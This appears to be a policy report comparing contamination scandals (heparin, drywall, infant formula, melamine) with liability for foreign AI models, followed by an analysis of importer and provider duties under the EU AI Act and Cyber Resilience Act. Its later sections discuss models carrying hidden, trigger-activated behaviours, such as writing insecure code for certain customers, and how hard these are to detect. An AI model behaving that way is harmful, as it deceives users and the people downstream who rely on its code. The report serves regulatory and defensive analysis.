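Clinicians noticed the problem before any laboratory identified the contaminant. On 7 January 2008, Missouri's health department told the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about allergic reactions in children on dialysis. The CDC found that most of the affected patients had received Baxter's heparin. According to *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the FDA recruited outside scientists in February, in early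 March published tests that could detect a contaminant, and identified the compound in mid-March. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, reports that 20 of 28 samples from the Changzhou plant contained it. The FDA later found it in lots dating back to 2006, according to 6abc's *Heparin*.

Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January but did not extend the recall until the end of February. Washington University Outlook's *Drama in the Dialysis Unit* explains that so many patients needed heparin that a shortage seemed more dangerous than the reactions, so the FDA waited until it was satisfied that other suppliers could meet demand. Baxter and 14 other American companies eventually recalled at least 11 drug products and 72 medical devices. Nelson, who testified for the House committee's staff, said that contaminated heparin from about 12 Chinese sources had reached manufacturers in 11 countries.

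The number of deaths remains uncertain. In mid-March the FDA had reports of 46 people who had died after receiving heparin, and according to BioPharm International, the agency had confirmed 19 of these deaths as related to the drug. By late April there were 81 reports, according to BioPharm International's *Heparin contamination more widespread first thought*. Each report records only that a patient received heparin and later died, though news coverage called the deaths "tied" to the contamination. GAO reviewed 94 death reports and concluded that the FDA could not link any death to contaminated heparin, because the data were limited and the patients' underlying illnesses could have killed them.

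The FDA never found the original source of the contamination. Four years later, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, those responsible had "yet to be identified or penalized". The FDA sent the Changzhou plant a warning letter and put its heparin on an import alert, but the plant belonged to an American company, and neither measure affected whoever had made the substitution. Patients and their families could only claim against American companies, such as Baxter and Scientific Protein Laboratories. The most useful change was the new tests, which the FDA used to screen all heparin products.

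### Chinese drywall, 2005 to 2020

Builders put defective Chinese drywall (plasterboard) into thousands of American homes between 2005 and 2008, mostly in Florida, Louisiana, Alabama, Mississippi and Virginia, according to Biz New Orleans' *$248 Million Settlement Reached with Chinese Drywall Maker*. Owners said the boards gave off fumes that corroded metal in appliances and fixtures. The drywall was defective but, unlike the melamine and the heparin, not obviously fraudulent. Ordinary drywall standards covered properties such as strength and fire resistance, so a board could meet them and still give off corrosive gas. The defect became apparent only when people lived in the houses and their pipes and wires began to fail.

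Because the drywall was already installed, repairs took the place of a recall. In December 2011 Knauf Plasterboard Tianjin, the Chinese arm of the German Knauf group, agreed to pay for repairs to about 4,500 properties, with no cap, and to create a separate fund of up to $30 million for other losses, including those of people who blamed the boards for health problems. One of the owners' lawyers valued the deal at between $800 million and $1 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Settlement reached in Gulf Chinese drywall cases* (2011). A year later, another of their lawyers valued five related settlements, including this one, at $1.1 billion, most of it from Knauf, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. Builders, suppliers, installers and insurers were also parties to these settlements, and more than 10,000 owners stood to benefit, according to the law firm blog Stoll Berne's *Judge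 approves five settlements in Chinese drywall class actions*. The totals are estimates because the final cost depended on the repairs. The number of people whose health suffered is much less certain than the number of damaged properties.

The other large maker, Taishan Gypsum, has links to the Chinese state and resisted for years before agreeing in August 2019 to pay $248 million. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana gave final approval on 10 January 2020, at least eleven years after the homes were built. After approval, the money was due in three instalments within 120 days. Some owners objected that the sum would not fully compensate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Final OK Given to $248 Million Chinese Drywall Settlement* (2020), and the judge replied that a settlement is a compromise.

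Firms in the middle of the chain did worse. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Drywall Maker to Settle Toxicity Claims for $248 Million* (2019) reports that the Taishan deal excluded builders, and that the judge had rejected their request to sue as a class a month earlier. A builder that had already paid for repairs could not get its money back through that settlement. Two American defendants, Porter-Blaine and Venture Supply, settled by assigning claims of their own to a class of owners, according to notices from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. If a firm may be unable to pay victims, it can use such an assignment to offer them its right of recourse, meaning its right to recover money from others in the chain.

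Congress responded with the Drywall Safety Act of 2012, which provided for a limit on sulphur in drywall and for labels that identify the maker.

### Infant formula, 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers add arachidonic acid oil, a fatty acid produced by a fungus, to infant formula for its nutritional value. From October 2024 a Chinese producer delivered batches that contained cereulide, a toxin made by the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. This kind of contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Heating does not destroy the toxin, according to *Product recalls following the detection of cereulide in infant formula* by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, so a test that looks only for living bacteria could miss it. The EU had no agreed level of cereulide at which a company should recall formula. The European Commission asked the EU's food safety agency for one only after the recalls had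 started, Food Safety Magazine reported.

Nestlé found the toxin at its plant in Nunspeet, in the Netherlands, in late November 2025 and announced a recall on 10 December. An analysis of 65 batches of oil delivered since April 2023 then showed that the contamination had begun in 2024 and was worst in July 2025, according to Food Safety News' *Infant formula contamination dates back to 2024* (2026). In January Nestlé extended its recall worldwide, and Danone, Lactalis and some smaller manufacturers also withdrew products, Just Food reported. *EU Tightens Import Rules on Chinese Baby Formula Ingredient After Recalls* (2026) puts the number of countries affected at 60.

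Official counts of the injured are incomplete. Between 19 December and 13 February, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom reported infants who had fallen ill after drinking formula. *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products*, an assessment by the EU's disease control agency (ECDC), describes most of the cases as mild, with some infants hospitalised for dehydration. It warns that countries have difficulty identifying cases, partly because the illness is hard to diagnose.

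The European Commission did not name the supplier, but according to Chinascope, media reports identified it as Cabio Biotech. The campaign group foodwatch wrote in *Infant formula scandal* (2026) that the Commission had told it the Chinese authorities were refusing to cooperate. It is too early to compare any compensation with the sums in the older cases, but regulators responded quickly. Since 26 February 2026, every shipment of the oil from China has needed an official certificate that it contains no cereulide, and EU border authorities were to check half of the shipments for the first two months. The Commission also published a recommended way of preparing samples for the test.

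### What the importers could have known

GlobeNewswire's *Sentencing for ChemNutra Over Misdemeanor Violations in Melamine Litigation* (2010), the company's own account, reports that American prosecutors said ChemNutra should have known its Chinese suppliers had kept the gluten away from government inspectors. They did not fault it for failing to find the melamine. The exporter had declared the shipments as a non-food product, which exempted them from mandatory inspection in China, according to an FDA report quoted in The Washington Times (2007). ChemNutra disputed that it could have known this. But an importer can at least ask, without any chemical testing, whether a shipment has been through the normal inspection for food.

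ChemNutra's chief executive told the House that the company had since learned of a similar fraud about thirty years earlier, in which somebody added urea, another nitrogen-rich chemical, to a comparable farm product. Buyers then tested that product for urea, but apparently did not ask what else could raise a nitrogen reading, although the weakness was in the protein test itself. An importer in 2006 could hardly have predicted melamine, but it could have known that someone might cheat the test. Heparin buyers had a more recent warning in the pet-food recall, though contaminated heparin had already been on the market for some months by then.

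Menu Foods stopped using the gluten on 6 March 2007 but left the food it had already made on sale for another ten days. Henderson defended the delay on the grounds that Menu produced more than a billion containers a year, had received only six direct complaints, and had test results showing nothing wrong. Those facts reasonably explain why Menu was not certain, but it was suspicious enough to protect its future production, and its customers had no warning about the food on the shelves.

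It is hard to show that liability made anyone test better. Menu told Congress in April 2007 that it now tested gluten, rice protein and corn gluten for melamine. Pet owners had already begun to sue, but Menu did not agree to pay them until a year later. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but Menu also faced a large recall bill and the loss of its customers' trust. The settlement's testing commitment expired almost two years before the court gave final approval. In the other cases, mainly regulators and legislators introduced new tests or limits. Testing generally improved only for the contaminant that had just caused the trouble. Buyers tested for urea after the urea fraud and for melamine after the melamine fraud, and neither test would have detected the imitation heparin.

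The foreign makers escaped liability to very different degrees. Knauf paid most of about a billion dollars, probably because it belonged to an international group with assets and a reputation outside China. Taishan also paid, but nearly eight years later. The Pink Sheet reported that American prosecutors indicted the gluten exporter, Xuzhou Anying, along with a trading company and the heads of both firms, but the AVMA describes the $24 million settlement as one with American and Canadian companies. In the heparin case, nobody could establish who had added the compound, so even a court with worldwide jurisdiction would have had no defendant.

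Being able to sue an importer is also of limited use if the importer is small, because it may not be able to pay. The pet owners' $32 million was about 38 times the value of ChemNutra's invoices for the gluten. They had a better chance of being paid because they could also sue the manufacturers whose food had harmed their pets, and because some defendants had insurance.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

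A claimant could more easily prove that a firm used an affected AI model than that a tin of pet food was contaminated, because contamination in goods is patchy. The New Jersey court pointed out that a pet owner who went to trial would have to prove that the food they bought was contaminated, since the recall had taken in plenty of clean food as a precaution. Exact copies of a model are all the same, so if one laboratory finds a hidden behaviour in the weights, every copy has it, and a victim has to show only which version a firm used. An old copy of the weights is also a perfect sample for later tests, whereas the investigators of the infant formula depended on somebody having kept the right batches of oil.

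The advantage disappears once a firm alters its copy, as Firm A did. Fine-tuning might weaken or strengthen a behaviour, so a finding about the developer's original release is a good reason to test Firm A's assistant but does not prove that the assistant has the same fault.

A more serious difference is that a model may misbehave only when a trigger appears. A chemist could find the imitation heparin in a contaminated vial even if that vial had hurt nobody. If the 28 samples from the Changzhou plant were typical, a buyer with the right test would have had about a 98 per cent chance of finding the compound by testing three samples. But if a model's trigger is rare, a tester may need tens of thousands of random prompts to hit it even once.

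In the melamine and heparin cases, most of the difficulty was in discovering the contamination. The FDA's forensic laboratory confirmed melamine within 24 hours of being sent samples of the gluten (Sundlof, 2007, *Testimony By Stephen F. Sundlof*), and the FDA had a working test for contaminated heparin about two months after Missouri's first report. From then on, any importer that failed to run the test had no good excuse. No comparable test exists for AI models. The three studies of insecure code each used a different measure, and a difference in rates does not show that a particular answer is contaminated. An importer could reasonably be expected to test for a published trigger, but passing that test would be much weaker evidence of safety than a negative melamine test is for gluten.

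Even with a reliable test, somebody would still have to decide how much bad behaviour is too much. In the formula case, for example, the Commission had to ask for a safe level of cereulide while recalls were already under way. Scientists can base a limit for a toxin on the dose that makes an infant ill. It is less clear how they would set one for a coding model that often writes insecure software for everyone and does so somewhat more often for certain customers.

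It would probably also be harder to prove that an AI model's hidden behaviour caused the harm. In the pet-food case, researchers at the University of Guelph found that melamine reacts with cyanuric acid, a second contaminant, to form crystals that matched those taken from animals that had eaten the food. Insecure code has no comparable marker to show what caused it. The heparin deaths are a closer parallel, because seriously ill patients also die without contaminated heparin, just as the models in these studies write plenty of hackable code without a trigger. Even with 94 death reports, medical expertise and a chemical test, the FDA could not connect any single death to the contaminant.

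Investigators of contaminated goods could usually trace the contamination back from the victims. Menu Foods compared its production records with the complaints and narrowed the search to seven common ingredients, and ChemNutra could name all four of its customers for the gluten. In the hospital example, an investigator would first see an intrusion into one hospital's records. Firm B may have no record of which parts of its software the assistant wrote, and Firm A does not tell its customers which model the assistant is built on. Two hospitals harmed by the same model could investigate for months without learning that their cases were connected.

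A developer or outsider who planted a hidden behaviour would resemble whoever added the melamine, while a behaviour that arose as a by-product of training would be more like the fumes from the drywall. The difference matters for punishment, but intermediaries paid in both cases, and ChemNutra was convicted without being accused of knowing about the fraud.

Menu Foods had a detailed specification, a certificate for each shipment and a supplier it could sue in America when the certificates turned out to be false. A firm that downloads a model without a contract, as Airbnb and DoorDash did, would have much less to rely on if it had to compensate a victim and tried to recover the money.

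## Whom the EU AI Act holds responsible for a foreign model

The EU AI Act's importer rule resembles those for appliances and food, but it covers only finished AI systems that carry a foreign company's name and that the Act classes as high-risk. A foreign model that a European firm downloads and builds into its own product has no importer under the Act. Instead, the Act puts duties directly on the foreign developer and requires it to appoint a representative in the EU, though many developers of open-weight models are exempt from appointing one. An integrator like Firm A takes over a developer's duties only in unusual cases.

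### What importers and distributors of high-risk systems must do

Broadly, an AI system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use in one of eight areas, such as employment, policing or critical infrastructure (Annex III of the Act), or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). Most systems are not high-risk. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

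The importer's duties are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*, part of an unofficial online edition of the Act. Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the importer must verify that:

- the provider has carried out the conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements;
- the provider has drawn up the technical documentation;
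- the system bears the CE marking and comes with the EU declaration of conformity and instructions for use;
- the provider has appointed an authorised representative, a person in the EU with a written mandate to carry out listed duties on its behalf.

The importer must hold the system back from the market if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system breaks the rules, or that someone has falsified the system or its documents. Under the same rule, the importer of the melamine-tainted gluten would have had to stop the sale because of the false certificates only if it had sufficient reason to doubt them. If the system presents a risk, which here means mainly one to health, safety or fundamental rights, the importer must tell the provider, the authorised representative and the national market surveillance authorities.

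The importer must also put its own name and address on the system, its packaging or its documents. It must keep copies of the instructions, the declaration and any certificate from an outside assessor for ten years, and give the authorities information when they ask for it and state their reasons. It must also make sure that storage and transport do not undermine the system's compliance, a duty that clearly comes from the rules for physical goods.

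A distributor has less to check than an importer. Under *Article 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it must check that the system has the CE marking, the declaration of conformity and instructions, that the provider has identified itself on the system and has a quality management system, and that the importer has added its own name. It must not supply the system if the information it already has gives it reason to think the system breaks the rules. If there is also a risk, it must tell the provider or the importer, but at this stage it need not tell the authorities.

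A distributor that discovers a problem after supplying the system must fix it, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that someone else in the chain does. If the system presents a risk, the distributor must also immediately inform the authorities and the provider or importer. Article 23 requires importers to report risks and cooperate with the authorities, but it has no equivalent provision for systems they have already sold. As worded, the Act therefore gives distributors a clearer duty to act after a sale than importers, which is odd because importers are closer to the foreign provider.

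None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Commission wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards and guidance, but the Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates.

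### Why a bare model has no importer

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of an importer as a person in the EU who places on the market "an AI system that bears the name or trademark" of someone established outside it. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, states that AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A file of weights is therefore not an AI system, and the firm that brings it into the EU is not an importer. A firm that passes the file on is not a distributor either, because that definition also covers only systems. The law firm Freshfields points out that the definition of a deployer is limited in the same way.

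The omission of models from the definition of "importer" looks deliberate, because the definitions of "provider", "authorised representative", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" all mention both AI systems and general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that others can build into many products. A court could try to read "importer" to include models in order to protect the public, but Article 23 would then give the importer almost nothing to do, because models do not go through a conformity assessment or carry a CE marking that the importer could verify.

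Article 23 does not apply to Firm A for three reasons, any of which would be enough. Firm A brought in a model rather than a system, it sells the result under its own name, and a coding assistant is not among the high-risk uses. The hospital software contains no AI, so the patient's injury came from a product that the AI Act does not regulate.

The gap also affects the supervision of developers. An importer of a high-risk system must check that the foreign provider has appointed a representative, but the Act does not require anyone to check this for a model. Firm A may download a model without asking whether its developer has met any of its duties under the Act.

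### The developer's duties and its representative in the EU

For general-purpose models, the Act holds the provider responsible, and the provider is normally the developer. This applies wherever the developer is established, provided that it places the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret placing on the market broadly. According to the copy published by PPC Land (2025), a developer places a model on the market by offering it there for the first time through an online service, a cloud platform or a public download site. If the developer uploads the model to someone else's site, such as Hugging Face, the developer is still the provider, rather than the site.

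The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists a provider's four basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell firms that want to build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties mostly concern records and disclosure, and none requires the developer to look for hidden behaviours.

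Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), and the Commission can designate other models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must test their models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Such testing could reveal a hidden behaviour, but it is meant to address large-scale harm. It is debatable whether slightly weaker code for some customers would count as such harm. A developer could argue that the effect is too small, while a regulator could reply that the same flaw might reach thousands of products.

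Some models are outside these rules. The guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, but they exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A coding model that can also hold a conversation and follow instructions on other subjects probably qualifies as general-purpose. The developer of a model that can only complete lines of code might have no duties as a model provider.

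A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Friedl (2025), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the EU already uses such representatives in its rules on data protection, online services and medical devices. Under Article 54 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative must verify that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, supply information to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and cooperate with the authorities. The authorities may deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer.

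A representative does part of an importer's job, since it gives regulators an address in the EU and someone who must check the developer's documentation. But it works for the developer and does not sell the model, so it cannot withhold it from the EU market. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, Article 54 requires it to resign and tell the AI Office why. The model can stay on the market in the meantime, with nobody in the EU representing its developer.

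### The open-source exemption

The developer of an open-weight model often needs no representative. The Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They also do not have to keep the technical documentation or supply information to integrators, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

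Under the guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or requires users to buy support to get it. Optional paid services do not end the exemption, so a developer that gives away the weights and also sells access to a hosted version can probably still claim it.

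The Commission justifies the exemption by citing the Act's recitals, on the grounds that open models contribute to research and growth and that publishing the weights and the other information makes them highly transparent. The first reason is sound, and it would be hard to expect a university group that gives away a model to retain a representative for ten years. The second is much weaker for hidden behaviours, which are hard to find even with the weights.

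The exemption might help an integrator somewhat against a developer that knowingly conceals a problem. According to the guidelines, the usage information a developer publishes must at least cover the model's capabilities and limitations. If a developer knew that its model wrote weaker code for certain customers and left this out, it arguably did not meet the condition and so was never exempt. The guidelines do not discuss such a case, and the argument would not work against a developer that did not know about the behaviour.

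Much therefore depends on the systemic-risk threshold. In 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the claim is that frontier Chinese models with 70 billion or more parameters have to meet the full systemic-risk duties whether or not they are open. But the Act's presumption depends on training compute (the number of operations), not on size. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

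6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is below 10^25, so unless the Commission designated the model, its developer could release it openly without appointing anyone in the EU.

### How an integrator becomes the provider of a system

Firm A is the provider of an assistant it developed itself, but under Article 25 a firm that buys a finished system can also become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen. The firm can put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. It can make a "substantial modification" to such a system, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Or it can give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

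The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider, including by disclosing known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

If a German company imported a Californian recruitment system and sold it under the Californian provider's name, it would be an importer and would have to carry out the checks in Article 23. If it sold the system under its own name instead, it would have all the duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment. Renaming a high-risk system therefore increases a firm's duties.

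Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the AI model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except when the tool is a general-purpose model. Airbnb and DoorDash, which have no contract with the Chinese developers whose models they use, would apparently need one if they built a high-risk system for Europe on those models. Many downloaders would find such an agreement hard to get, because a developer that gives its model away to everyone has little reason to negotiate with each firm that downloads it. It is unclear whether a standard licence could count as the agreement.

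### The one-third test for modified models

Article 25 covers AI systems. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after another firm has modified it. The Commission tried to fill this gap in its guidelines, under which a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

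Very little fine-tuning comes near that threshold. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters much the same, so the test is effectively a comparison of the amounts of data. If the developer trained Firm A's model on 15 trillion tokens, Firm A would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. A company that fine-tunes on its own examples might use 100 million tokens, or 1/150,000 of the original amount.

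The threshold changes if the integrator does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. It is then a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the lower threshold would correspond to about 79 billion tokens:

(10^23 ÷ 3) ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^10

Firm A would still be far below it. But if a developer says nothing about its training, an integrator could become a provider after doing about one sixty-third of the training otherwise needed.

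The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and may revise it. It reasonably explains that any change using so much compute is likely to be significant, but the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a change using much less can be significant too. If Firm A accidentally introduced a hidden behaviour through a small, tampered dataset, it would have changed the model in the way that matters most to the patient while using far less compute than the threshold. The wider test of "significant change" might still cover this, but the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third criterion as though it were the whole test.

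According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a firm that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification. It adds details of its own data and methods to the developer's documentation, but does not have to account for the foreign model underneath. However, if the original model had systemic risk, the modified version counts as having it too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the full systemic-risk duties. Anysphere, which built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, would have to compare its own training with Moonshot's to know whether it exceeds the threshold.

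The test does not depend on whose name is on the model. A firm that renames a high-risk system becomes its provider, but when a firm renames a downloaded model or fine-tunes it lightly, the original developer remains the model's provider. Users may then have no way of knowing who developed the model.

### Models whose developers keep out of the EU

The guidelines make an integrator responsible for a foreign model in one situation, which is the closest thing in EU guidance to an importer rule for models. Suppose an American company obtains a Chinese model outside the EU, builds it into an application and sells the application in Europe. The Commission considers the model to have entered the EU market inside the application. The Chinese developer is normally the model's provider, even if it never offered the model to anyone in Europe. But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear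 and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in systems meant for the EU, the company that built the application becomes the model's provider.

The guidelines do not cover a German firm that downloads such a model in Germany in breach of its licence. The same reasoning would probably make that firm the provider, since the developer has done what it can to stay out of the EU and the firm has brought the model in.

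The rule ensures that someone who sells in Europe has the provider's duties, but a firm may be unable to carry them out. The guidelines limit the duties of a firm that modifies a model to its own changes, but they set no such limit for this firm. It would have to document how the developer trained and tested the model and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. The open-source exemption would probably not help, because a licence that excludes European users does not allow everyone to use the model. In effect, the rule bars firms from selling products in the EU that contain such a model.

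The Act also lets a developer influence who is responsible through its licence. If the licence clearly excludes the EU, the integrator becomes the model's provider. If the licence doesn't mention the EU and the developer releases the weights openly, the developer remains the provider but has few duties and perhaps no representative. A cautious integrator would therefore have fewer duties under the Act if it chose a model whose licence didn't mention the EU.

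These guidelines are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading. According to CERRE, in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing further guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. It does not appear to have published final versions by early December.

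### What this means for Firm A

The table shows how Firm A's position would change with the way it obtained and sold the technology.

| Route | Firm A's role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it lightly and sells a coding assistant under its own name (the actual case) | Provider of the assistant; the developer remains provider of the model | Transparency duties where they apply; no high-risk duties |
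| Builds the same assistant on the developer's online service | The same | The same |
| Modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute | Provider of the assistant and, usually, of the modified model | Model duties, limited to the modification; also systemic-risk duties if the original had systemic risk |
| Uses a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU | Provider of the assistant and probably of the model | All the model duties |
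| Sells a finished foreign high-risk system under the foreign name | Importer | Article 23, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Sells the same system under its own name | Provider under Article 25 | All the duties of a high-risk provider, from the same dates |
| Rents out access to a foreign model under the developer's name | None for the bare model | None under Articles 23 and 24 |

The transparency duties have applied since August 2026. They include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, which would not have helped the patient.

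The last row covers the domestic cloud host, the closest match to a traditional importer. If the host added enough software to turn the model into an AI system that still carried the foreign developer's name, it could become an importer under the Act. It would then have duties under Article 23 only if that system were high-risk.

Large European companies are in a position similar to Firm A's. According to 虎嗅网, the engineering group Siemens is building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal. Siemens would be the provider of any AI system it sells under its own name, while Alibaba would normally remain the provider of Qwen.

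### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

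On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that acts as a representative for such companies, so the firm has an interest in developers taking this duty seriously.

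No public case appears to have been brought yet against a Chinese or other foreign developer for not having a representative in the EU. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because the powers are only four months old, many open-weight developers need no representative, and providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-R1, the model in CrowdStrike's tests, came out in January 2025 and so probably benefits from the later deadline. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models, he was answering a question about the American company OpenAI.

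Chinese model developers were also missing from the roughly 190 organisations that had signed an EU code on marking AI-generated content by August. That code is voluntary and deals with a different part of the Act, so their absence does not show they are breaking the rules on models.

Firm A can complain to the AI Office if it thinks a developer has broken its duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a new complaint channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The channel covers failings in documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity. But if the developer is exempt from the documentation rules, Firm A may have little to complain about even after it finds a hidden behaviour.

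National authorities, not the AI Office, will do most of the supervision of importers and distributors once their duties begin. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

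## What importers must check before sale, and what could be checked in a model

An importer of kettles can check the papers, the supplier or the kettles themselves. To check the papers, it looks for evidence that someone has carried out the required procedures, such as the CE marking and a test certificate. To check the supplier, it might visit the factory or find out how often its products have caught fire. To check the kettles themselves, it has to test the wiring. The importer duties in Article 23 of the AI Act are almost entirely about papers, which can be false, as the certificates that came with the melamine-tainted gluten were.

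Existing rules for software, food and cars combine these checks in different ways. Their drafters did not have importers of AI models in mind, but the software rules will probably apply to Firm A anyway, and the food and car rules suggest what a duty for models might look like.

### Software: papers for importers, due diligence for manufacturers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Article 19 requires importers to ensure before sale that the manufacturer has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. They must also ensure that the product bears the CE marking, comes with instructions, and shows who made it and when security support ends. Importers must hold documents proving that these requirements are met.

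Article 19 is stricter than the AI Act's importer rule in two respects. It allows importers to sell only products that meet the security requirements, so an importer that sells an insecure product breaks the rule even if its paperwork is complete. And if an importer learns after the sale that a product does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, whereas the AI Act puts such a duty on distributors but not on importers. Under Article 19, an importer must also tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that "non-technical risk factors" may make a product a significant risk, even if nobody has found a flaw in it. EU cybersecurity law uses that phrase for things like a foreign government's influence over a supplier.

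Firm A is not an importer under this Act either. Article 21 treats an importer that sells a product under its own name as the manufacturer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's final guidance also treats anyone who assembles bought-in or adapted components into a new product under their own name as the manufacturer. Firm A would therefore have a manufacturer's duties, including the Article 13(5) duty on third-party components.

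Article 13(5) requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence so that these components do not compromise the security of its product. It expressly covers free and open-source components that nobody supplies commercially. The duty applies even if the manufacturer has no contract with the component's maker and the maker has no presence in Europe, so it suits downloaded models much better than the AI Act's importer rule does. The duty arguably covers model weights, although the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code and weights are only numbers. Weights do nothing without the code that runs them, and a rule that covered the code but not the weights would make little sense.

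Under the Act's preamble, a manufacturer should consider one or more of four checks on a component, depending on the risk. It can look for a CE marking, check that the component gets regular security updates, search public vulnerability databases, or carry out additional security tests. The first three would achieve very little with a downloaded model. A model that its developer gives away will usually have no CE marking. Developers tend to release new models rather than repair old ones, so there may be no update history to check. Vulnerability databases mostly record specific flaws in specific versions of software, and it is hard to see how one would record a tendency to write somewhat weaker code for some customers. Only the tests could reveal a hidden behaviour, but a firm that searched a database instead could argue that it had followed the preamble.

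The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 weakens that argument. Under the draft, a manufacturer should work out what its product needs from a component and verify that the component provides it. The supplier's documents can serve as evidence, and the manufacturer may add functional tests where appropriate. The manufacturer may not use cost as a reason to leave an unacceptable risk untreated. A coding assistant needs a model that writes reasonably secure code, and few developers' documents would establish that their model does.

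Whether Firm A has these duties depends on how it delivers the assistant. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers software that a user installs, including browser extensions, but generally not a web application that the user only opens in a browser. A plug-in for a programmer's editor would therefore be covered, but the same assistant on a website probably would not be, even though the model and the risk would be identical. If the plug-in relied on the foreign developer's online service, Firm A would have to treat that service much like a component under the Commission's draft. In one of the draft's examples, a bank that adds another company's support chat to its app has to isolate the chat from its core banking functions, control what data passes between them and validate the content.

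Article 13(5) does not require Firm B, which makes the hospital software, to investigate the assistant, because the assistant is a tool Firm B used and not a component of what it sells. But under the draft guidance, a manufacturer must itself meet the security requirements for what it develops, and code that an assistant wrote for Firm B would seem to count as Firm B's own work. The Act also requires manufacturers to test the security of their products regularly. The Act could therefore have protected the patient without anyone examining the model, unless the hospital software was a medical device, for which the EU has separate rules.

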